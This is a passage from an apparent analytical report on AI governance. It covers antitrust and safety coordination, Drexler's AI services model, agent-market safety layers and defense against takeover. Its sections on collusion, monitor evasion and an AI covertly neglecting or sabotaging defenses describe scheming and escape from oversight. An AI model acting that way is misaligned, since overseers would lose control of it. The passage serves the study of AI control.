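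One of his measures is to restrict non-compete clauses, which temporarily stop departing employees from taking their knowledge to a rival or founding one. The FTC tried to ban most non-competes in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. A ban would change less in AI than in other industries, because California, where most leading American developers are based, already does not enforce these clauses. A ban could matter more in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year.

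Buterin also proposes a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is. He compares it to the EU's carbon border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. Suppose the tax takes 10% of revenue from a fully closed product and falls to zero as the company shares more of its technology. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $5 billion a year to keep everything secret, and would share if secrecy were worth less than that. But a developer that expected an intelligence explosion would consider $5 billion cheap, so the tax would be weakest against the company most likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The government would also have to decide how much to lower the tax for publishing weights, training methods or data.

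The third measure is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for tools that connect to a company's platform without its permission. For example, an AI agent could use a shopping site for its user even if the retailer wants customers to use the retailer's own assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that did this. Companies that build such tools would need legal protection from these lawsuits, but the protection would have to exclude malicious agents, which also connect without permission.

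Requiring developers to share their technology spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A tax that rewards publication might push a developer to release model weights it would otherwise withhold as unsafe. A government could avoid part of this problem by giving the tax credit for sharing safety techniques or licensing a model to rivals under supervision, but not for publishing models with dangerous abilities in hacking or biology.

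### Rules borrowed from banking

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators sorted the world's most important banks into five tiers. Banks in higher tiers must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The extra requirement rises from 1% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, in the lowest tier to 3.5% in the top tier. Regulators keep the top tier empty to discourage banks from growing into it, since a bank that did would face the largest increase between tiers.

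Chin and colleagues apply part of this idea to AI to protect against common-cause failures. They suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance to the rest of society, along with money and infrastructure for newcomers. They describe the empty top tier as a feature of bank regulation but do not specify one for AI.

Tiered rules for AI could start with outside audits and reports of serious incidents. A developer whose model ran a large share of hospitals and power grids might also have to prove that those facilities could switch to another developer's model within a day. The top tier, which no developer would have reached yet, could begin at, say, half of all essential services and require the developer to license its model to competitors. Small developers would avoid most of the cost of compliance, which falls hardest on them under uniform safety rules.

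The comparison with banks works well for common-cause failures, since in both cases society depends too heavily on one company. It is weaker for takeover, because capital pays for losses after a bank fails, but no reserve would make up for a misaligned AI seizing control. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use, where it would have no customers and so would not appear important. The tiers would therefore have to account for computing power and the abilities of unreleased models as well as market share.

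### May rivals agree to slow down?

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model cannot make agreements, and competition law stops real developers from making some. Hua and Belfield wrote in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) that developers may need to cooperate to make AI safe, but the law exists to keep them competing.

The conflict became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before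 starting. He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). (The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explained that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only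 to their doing so together. But the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that is accurate, no company is likely to slow down on its own.

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. An article in Lawfare explains that a coordinated pause looks like an output limit because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. A safety motive might not protect such an agreement, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

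Still, the plaintiffs must show that an agreement existed. Four executives who praise the same idea in public on the same day may each have reached that view independently, and courts usually want more evidence than just similar behavior. A written pact on how fast to train new models would be much riskier for the companies than those public statements.

Many people doubted the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the leaders from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request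 a ruse. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Whether a slowdown would entrench the leader depends on who slows down. If only the leaders slowed, followers would catch up and plurality would increase. If every developer slowed equally, the present order would last longer, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. An agreement to slow down could also include rules that keep newcomers out, which is a good reason not to let the leaders write it alone.

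Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Most competition lawyers seem to prefer a smaller step. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), published in November, presents the views of a panel that includes former senior enforcers. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One respondent thought developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and preferred regulation set in advance. Another objected to letting competition officials accept less competition in exchange for safety, because those officials have no expertise in safety. The Chamber is a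 business group that chose its own panel and quoted it anonymously, so the report is a useful set of arguments but not a survey of the profession.

The companies have had little official guidance. The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the new version to protect most collaborations whose members together have at most 20% of the market, or 25% for joint research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with an estimated 88% of business API use, would be far above either limit, so they would need a rule specifically for safety work. Congress could model one on the existing exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, as another article in Lawfare suggests. An American rule would still not protect the companies from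 European competition law.

The best compromise is probably to treat sharing safety information differently from agreeing on the pace of development. Developers could tell each other about dangerous behavior in their models, test each other's systems and share ways to prevent accidents without promising to delay a product. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If everyone needs to slow down, a government can set a limit that binds all developers, and developers can lobby for it together without breaking competition law. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do not object to that either.

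### Can competition law handle a security threat?

According to the Mercatus Center, US competition law mainly aims to protect competition for the benefit of consumers, by keeping prices low and quality high. Officials and judges usually decide case by case whether a practice harms consumers. But a developer could offer excellent AI at low prices while gaining enough power to override a government. A court might find no violation, because customers would have no complaint about price or quality. Three developers that competed for customers would also count as separate competitors under the law, even if they all took orders from the same government.

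A court case can also take too long to stop one AI developer from dominating. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies almost five years later, in September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At that pace, they would gain about 68 points during a case as long as Google's, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

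Rules that apply in advance are faster. Companies that come under the DMA have six months to comply, during which the best models would gain about 7 points. Merger review is faster still, because large deals usually have to wait for approval. Competition policy is therefore best at preventing a gradual loss of plurality through acquisitions, exclusive contracts and locked-in customers. If one developer's lead grew from three months to a year because its AI had begun speeding up its own research, no competition authority could respond in time unless it already had access to unreleased models and the legal power to act on what it found.

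## Could many limited AI services replace a single general agent?

Many limited AI services could probably do most of the work people want from a general agent, and people could check that work more easily. But customers like agents that handle a whole job, and by December 2026 the leading developers' main products were general models that work as agents for long stretches. Dividing work among services is still a useful way to organize those models, but it does less than it may seem to keep control of AI spread among many parties, because one company can own all the services.

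### General capability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote *Markets and Computation* with Miller, thought people imagined superintelligence as a mind with its own goals because humans were the only model they had. In a 2018 talk and a 2019 report, both called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he started instead from how developers make AI systems and what customers do with them.

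Developers train an AI system, test it, release it and use what they learn to build the next version. The released system doesn't have to keep learning or be able to change itself. Drexler pointed out that people call a child intelligent because it can learn, and an expert intelligent because they can solve hard problems. Humans do both with one brain, but AI developers can separate the ability to learn from the ability to solve problems.

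Customers use these products for services, which Drexler defines as tasks with limits on time and resources. One of his examples is translation. A program that translates chemistry textbooks would do better if it understood chemistry, history and human psychology, and it might eventually know more about them than any person. It would still only translate the texts it was given, and it would be idle between them.

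The whole collection of services then provides general capability, growing until it covers nearly every task. One of these services is developing new services. If a hospital needs a program that doesn't exist, a development service could ask the staff what they want, suggest designs, and train and test a system. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, where "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence.

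If AI services take over more and more human tasks, they will also take over more and more of AI research. One service might write code, another choose training settings, and another test the results. Each improvement would speed up the next, so an intelligence explosion could happen without any AI system rewriting itself.

Drexler argued that people could supervise automated AI research without slowing it down. They would set the goals and monitor the results from outside, without approving each experiment. He expected most of the danger to come from applications, reasoning that a better training method doesn't affect the world until someone builds a product with it. That seems too optimistic, because AI systems doing the research would run code on the developer's computers and could cause harm before anyone releases a product.

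Agents are one optional product in this model. A self-driving car has to plan and act, so Drexler counts it as an agent, but its task ends when the passengers arrive. He claims developers can get general capability without building an open-ended agent that improves itself.

### Building a factory with separate systems

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler divides the work of proposing, choosing, carrying out and overseeing plans among different systems and people. Suppose a company wants to build a battery factory within three years for at most $2 billion.

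1. Five AI systems from different developers each design a factory without seeing the others' work.
2. Other systems criticize the designs. One looks for fire hazards, another checks the costs, and another searches the control software for hidden back doors.
3. The company's managers choose a design. One might cost $1.6 billion, another might use half as much water, and another might be ready six months sooner.
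4. Specialized systems carry out the plan. The system that orders steel has a budget and a deadline, and it can't change the design.
5. Monitoring systems compare the work with the budget, the schedule and the law. They report to the managers, who can revise the plan.

The design systems could still manipulate the managers, depending on how developers train the systems. Suppose an honestly described design is worth 100 to the company and has a 50% chance of acceptance. A worse design is worth 60, but exaggerated promises raise its chance of acceptance to 90%. If developers reward expected value to the company, the first design scores 50 and the second scores 54, so training encourages exaggeration.

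Drexler would instead score each design by what it would be worth if the managers accepted it. The scores are then 100 and 60, and a system gains nothing by overselling its design. But nobody finds out how well a rejected design would have worked, so developers have to rely on estimates. Drexler also warned that competition favors advice that appeals to customers, even when that advice is bad for them.

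### Why limited tasks should be safer

The usual worry about a very capable agent is that almost any long-term goal gives it reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. A system that orders steel for one factory has much less reason to do either, because its task soon ends. If developers also grade it on cost, it does better by using fewer computers. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his work, Drexler adds that good plans include steps for revising the plan. A manager who changes the instructions is therefore not interfering with the system's goal.

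People also don't have to trust every system, as long as other systems catch its faults. Vaid's AI reviewer caught cheating by copies of the same model, which is some evidence that giving systems different roles helps.

But limiting a task does not limit the methods a system uses to complete it. The models that broke into real organizations in 2026 were only working on short hacking exercises. The factory's steel-ordering system should therefore have no access to the control software, even if the system has no apparent reason to tamper with that software.

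It is also hard to separate services from general agents, which Drexler placed on a spectrum with no sharp boundary. A system that coordinates the whole project for three years, remembers what happened and reassigns work would be close to the kind of agent he wanted to avoid.

### Could the services collude?

Suppose the system that designs the factory hides a back door in the control software. The managers are safe if a critic finds it and reports it, but not if all the critics decide to help the designer. Drexler listed conditions that make this kind of collusion easier or harder:

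| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one system refusing | The plot can still work | The plot fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information passes through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
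| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all the systems | Incomplete |

Drexler noted that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Using several competing designs and varied critics improves the result. A model that starts each job without memories of earlier ones behaves more consistently and has no chance to form a partnership with other systems.

Having more systems helps only if a plot needs nearly all of them. A dictator may keep a small inner circle because a coup needs only enough plotters, and a larger circle contains more candidates. Adding critics is safer when any one of them can expose a back door, because hiding it would require all of them to cooperate. But more critics also raise more false alarms. If ten critics each independently object to 10% of sound designs, about 65% of sound designs will receive at least one objection, and managers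 may start to ignore the critics.

Yudkowsky argued that such conditions would not restrain systems much more intelligent than humans. He thought that if twenty of these systems could all do better by cooperating, they would find a way to do it. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict the others' reasoning and choose to cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. He agreed that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubted that developers could set an AI's goals that precisely.

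Drexler replied that Yudkowsky would need something close to a proof that systems collude under every possible arrangement, while he needs only one arrangement that prevents it. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the whole approach, but the factory's managers can't use it to judge whether their own arrangement prevents collusion. Developers can reward a critic for exposing faults without knowing whether it has any lasting preference for doing so. If the designer and the critics run on the same model, they may also share flaws.

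Yudkowsky also objected that AIs that check each other for deception must be good at reasoning about minds and deception, which is a dangerous skill in a misaligned AI. He thought it would be less dangerous to build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds, though he still expected that to fail. In the factory, the systems that check costs and fire hazards could have a similarly narrow focus, but the system that looks for deliberate back doors would have to reason about deception.

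### Why agents might win anyway

People were debating tool AI, which gives people information and leaves the actions to them, before Drexler's report. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents can act without waiting for people, which gives their owners an economic advantage. They may also become more intelligent, because an AI that learns to choose actions can also learn which data to study, how long to think and when to search the internet.

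Human approval causes less delay if people approve plans instead of every action. Suppose a job has 100 steps that each take an AI one minute, and each approval takes ten minutes. The job takes 1,100 minutes if people approve every step, but 140 if they only approve plans for four stages. The remaining 40 minutes of delay may be acceptable when building a factory, but it is too long in high-speed trading, where firms already let software act without human approval.

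Branwen's second argument has held up better. Developers now train models to use tools, search for information and decide how long to work on a problem, and these abilities make the models better at answering questions as well as acting. This weakens Drexler's claim that general agents would offer little extra value, though it doesn't refute his whole model, since he never proposed banning agents.

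Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that more powerful services can compete better with a unified agent but are individually harder to make safe.

Ngo used his own essay as an example. As he wrote, he drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and that impression changed along the way. He didn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Developers could let a network learn its own internal division of labor, but people might not understand the parts. Systems that learn a whole task at once had already outperformed those with human-designed divisions. Many jobs also need the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to train one general system than to train many separate systems in those abilities.

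Ngo also expected pressure to remove people. Shareholders may see no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. They could then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as increasing the company's value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Ngo also worried about the service that assigns work to the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complex plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler's approach could divide this job too, for instance by having one system propose assignments and another check them, but that would slow the whole system down. Ngo still thought a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe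 than a unified one. His main doubt was whether it could stay competitive.

Services also give people dangerous power, even if no AI rebels. Someone could use one service to design a weapon, another to order the parts and a third to write the control software. Drexler listed this risk among those of his model, along with the risk that services would help people build unsafe agents. In his 2018 talk, he said he worried more about people using AI than about AI systems acting on their own.

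If many companies offer AI services, more people could misuse them. If one company offers them all, it can refuse suspicious requests, but its owners could use the services to seize power. Drexler's model doesn't settle whether one company or many would offer the services. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) recalled that Drexler could easily imagine the entire set fitting on one floor of Google DeepMind's building, in which case one company would control them all.

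### How well did the forecast hold up?

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, and he did not foresee that language models would become so general. In 2023 he wrote that he had imagined specialized systems for specialized tasks, but that one language model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them. He still saw no good argument that one powerful agent was safer or more valuable than a team of task-focused ones, and noted that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

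The economics of training explain much of the change. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives a hypothetical example in which automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating 100 tasks would cost $100 trillion, and companies would start with the most profitable ones. If a general model instead cost $999 billion, and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but all 100 would cost only about $1.1 trillion. Automation could therefore spread suddenly. Only a few companies could afford the general model, so regulators would have fewer companies to supervise.

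By January 2026, agents could do substantial work without constant attention. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) describes setting several agents to work before a hike and returning to research reports that would each have taken him about a week. Another agent copied his newsletter archive and built a search system for it in under an hour. A year earlier, the AI could do the separate steps but not chain them together. Clark works for Anthropic, which sells these agents, so his experience may not be typical.

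Clark's account partly fits Drexler's model, because a person gave each agent a limited job and looked at the results. But Clark also expected to build "lieutenant agents" that would assign work to other agents while he slept. Ngo predicted this step, in which people hand over coordination as well as the work.

| Drexler's expectation in 2019 | State of AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research task by task | Largely correct. AI writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research |
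| Developers can separate learning from use | Mostly correct. Most products run on models with fixed weights, though agents can keep notes |
| Systems with broad knowledge can do narrow tasks | Correct, but a narrow task doesn't guarantee safe methods |
| Many specialized systems provide the services | Mostly wrong about the underlying models, which are general and come from a few companies |
| General agents offer little extra value | Wrong about demand, since general agents are a main product |

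In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler judges his own record more favorably. He writes that systems with several components now dominate, and that "agentic" products mostly organize work on particular tasks. This fairly describes how people use many agents. Developers sell access to them as a service, and customers often assign copies different roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer. But the copies often run on the same general model, so they lack the different origins that Drexler wanted in systems that check each other.

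In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one critic argued that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and almost the same values, so they were closer to one agent than to a society of services. The article's writer replied that the copies did not plan together for long-term goals. The evidence from 2026 is still mixed. Vaid's agents copied each other's cheating, but the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed involved no coordination between copies.

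### General intelligence from a market of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, build on Drexler's idea but suggest that general capability could emerge before anyone notices, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze them. The group could write the report even if none of its members could do so alone. If enough groups formed for enough kinds of work, the network could have general intelligence even though no single agent did.

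Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect cost to push AI toward many specialized agents. A company has little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared communication standards also make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. But one reason for combining agents has weakened. The paper puts most models' limit on software tasks below three hours, but by December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. General capability may therefore arrive in a single model first. The proposed rules would still be useful, because Tomašev and colleagues also intend them for groups of fully general agents.

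Their plan has four layers of protection. The market needs rules, each agent must meet basic safety standards, monitors must watch the whole network, and outside institutions must provide laws, insurance and liability. The market's rules would change what agents can do and what it costs them:

- Every agent has an identity that links it to a legal owner, and a permanent record shows what it did.
- Agents work in a sandbox, a closed environment where people or software check what goes in and out.
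- Agents pay for harm they cause to others. For example, one that fills a shared database with 95% repeated material pays a high fee.
- Automatic brakes slow or stop trading between agents if activity rises suddenly or one group takes too much computing power.
- Agents put down a deposit before high-risk work and lose it if an independent AI judge finds malice or negligence.

Suppose an agent can gain $1 million by cheating, has a 20% chance of getting caught, and keeps the money either way. The deposit it would lose if caught must be more than $5 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. A deposit could deter an agent that makes money for its owner, but it would not deter a misaligned agent that was trying to seize control and didn't care about its owner's deposit.

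Monitors would look for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that communicate heavily and gather resources. Agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers to be secret and change over time.

The plan faces a conflict between safety and usefulness. Agents in a completely closed sandbox can't do much for customers, but every connection to the outside is a possible escape route. People could approve important actions, but the agents might produce too many requests for anyone to check properly. Safety checks also take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers pay extra for certified agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a companion paper, distinguishes markets that people design from ones that arise on their own, and closed markets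 from open ones. It treats the unplanned, open kind, which would be the hardest to control, as the default.

If the rules worked, this kind of market might be easier to govern than one very capable agent, because overseers could see transactions between agents even if they couldn't understand each agent's reasoning. But someone would have to run the identity register, hold the deposits and be able to stop the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture these controls and use them as weapons. They propose several independent overseers and limits on the power any group of agents can gather. The market would still depend on some central power, because the overseers need enough authority to enforce the rules on every participant.

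## Can defense keep up in a world of many powerful AI systems?

Defense can probably keep up with attack in cybersecurity if organizations install the protections that AI makes possible. Defending against biological attacks is harder because cleaner air, disease detection and vaccines take years to reach everyone. Keeping many AI systems in balance depends on defense in both areas. If many people and groups have powerful AI, someone will likely use it to attack, and no central authority would be strong enough to stop every attempt.

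### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could instead make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not keep the method secret for long, since others would rediscover it, and governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal. Punishment would not deter everyone. If one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the consequences, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of 8 billion.

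Bostrom suggests that persuading half of those people to change their minds might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, and in most cases the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More precisely, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from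 breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four ways the world could be vulnerable. The last column adds a possible counterpart for each in a world of many AI systems.

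| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Possible counterpart with many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Small groups can cause mass destruction | An AI model helps five people make a pandemic virus |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful actors gain by attacking first | One AI power disables a rival's data centers before the rival can do the same |
| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight harm, and it adds up | Automated companies use up air and water |
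| Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment destroys the Earth) | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody expects | All developers adopt a training method that makes AI misaligned |

Advocates of plurality need an answer to this hypothesis because plurality deliberately preserves much of the semi-anarchic condition, with many independent controllers and nobody above them. Bostrom's general solution is very effective policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges serious downsides but leaves others to weigh them. Anyone who controlled such a system would be very hard to resist, and plurality is supposed to prevent that kind of power.

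He also recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. He calls this differential technological development, and it is similar to Buterin's proposal. It doesn't help if protection is still much harder than destruction once both technologies are mature.

In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable, saying he had yet to see data showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking. This is a fair challenge to claims about the past, but past data are a poor guide to AI models whose hacking ability has changed greatly within a year.

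### Why d/acc is both defensive and decentralized

Buterin calls his program d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." In his essay *d/acc* (2025), he argues that defense and decentralization support each other. If attacking is easy, small countries and communities can't protect themselves, so they either fight until the strongest wins or accept a protector who then stays in charge. If defense is easy, they can remain independent, as Switzerland has.

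Decentralization also makes defense more reliable, because a central protector can make mistakes that affect everyone. Buterin's example is Covid. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic.

His program covers four fields:

| Field | Threat | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|
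| Biological | An engineered pandemic | Clean indoor air, early detection, vaccines that local facilities can make |
| Cyber | AI takes over computers | Mathematical proofs that software is secure, isolating programs from each other, secure chips |
| Information | AI persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other | User-written corrections on social media, prediction markets, a personal AI that checks claims |
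| Physical | Drones, or loss of power and supplies | Local security forces, solar panels and batteries, local manufacturing |

Many of these defenses are hard to make money from. A company that publishes its vaccine recipe so that any hospital can make the vaccine gives up its main source of income. Buterin therefore wants new ways to fund work that benefits everyone. In one, jurors compare pairs of projects from a small sample, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of other projects.

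The criticism he finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies may not be enough, and governments may also have to slow down dangerous ones. He offers two fallbacks and calls both temporary.

### Liability and a pause button

One fallback is legal liability, which Buterin would place first on the people who use an AI, because they decide what it does, and then also on the companies that offer or develop it, because they can afford to pay. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable. If an AI took over a laboratory's machines to make a virus, the laboratory would pay part of the damages, so every laboratory would have a reason to secure its machines.

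Liability is weak against the worst disasters. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay at most 1% of it, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and they usually can't be sued in this way.

If liability is not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that lets them run only if they receive weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down civilian developers and exempt an army. Laptops and phones would not need signatures.

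The pause would give each of the three bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. That is a lot of central power for a decentralized program to rely on, though it would let them only stop AI, not use it. The pause would also lose its effect over time. Buterin expects that software that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

### Could the second-strongest AI protect everyone?

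One ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a complete failure of defense. A misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings by then. He also argues that programmers could defend against hacking by using AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it, and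 that people could use a slightly weaker AI of their own to point out when a stronger one is manipulating them. At first, it might be enough for politicians, officials and some company staff to have this help.

His argument holds only if the leading AI does not already control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need defenses.

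Imperfect defenses can still deter an attack. Suppose an AI would get 70% of what it wants by keeping the peace, all of it if an attack succeeded, and nothing if the attack failed. It gains by attacking only if the chance of success is above 70%, so defenses that lower the chance to 60% would deter it. The same defenses would not deter an AI that expects people to replace it next year, since it has little to lose.

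In the LessWrong comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack with careful preparation. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too large for the rival to overcome during an intelligence explosion, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its defenses. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, though he expected companies to merge. At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and he feared that aligning an AI would set a company back more than three months.

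Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeoff, thought a six-month lag would be tolerable because taking over and building broad physical infrastructure would both take years. He saw this as a reason against merging all AI development into one project. If only one developer solved alignment, its AI could still protect everyone.

Davidson's point depends on what the attack requires. Suppose a rival AI is six months behind the leading AI and needs 18 months to install defenses. If the leading AI needs 24 months to build an army of robots, the defenses are ready just in time. If it needs only six months to make and release a virus, the defenses are 18 months late. Slow construction helps the defender only when the attacker has more to build. People would need to have most of the defenses against hacking and disease in place before the leading AI became dangerous.

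Kokotajlo also worried that a misaligned AI might build the defenses. If a company and its government trusted it, the AI could run many impressive defensive projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop it from taking over. Davidson suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defenses and comparing their list with the AI's. A good idea that the AI had left out would be a warning sign, and developers could train the AI not to hold back.

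Kokotajlo doubted that this would work and compared the situation to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Many people want the company to adopt rules that limit its own power, but when it does something else, they can't agree on whether it is acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company whose whole staff demanded certain defenses would have much more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trust their AI and only a few employees are suspicious. So Davidson's test is useful mainly if developers use it before they are convinced their AI is safe.

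Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that in the scenario all the best AIs are on the same side, so humans would be relying on the attackers to build their defenses. He thought Buterin's argument needed a much more multipolar world, and doubted that simply adding companies would create one, since their AIs might be too similar.

Yudkowsky had not read Buterin's essay, but he objected to the general idea that defensive AI will stay ahead. AI chatbots had apparently drawn some users into psychosis, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He also noted that even after Covid, governments did not end gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses against the next pandemic. These examples are a reason to doubt that people will build good defenses in time, even though Buterin's argument shows that they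 could.

### When more investment favors the defender

AI will make both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model to work out which side gains. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have

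S = A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that the defender has missed. If N is 100 and both sides find the same number, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

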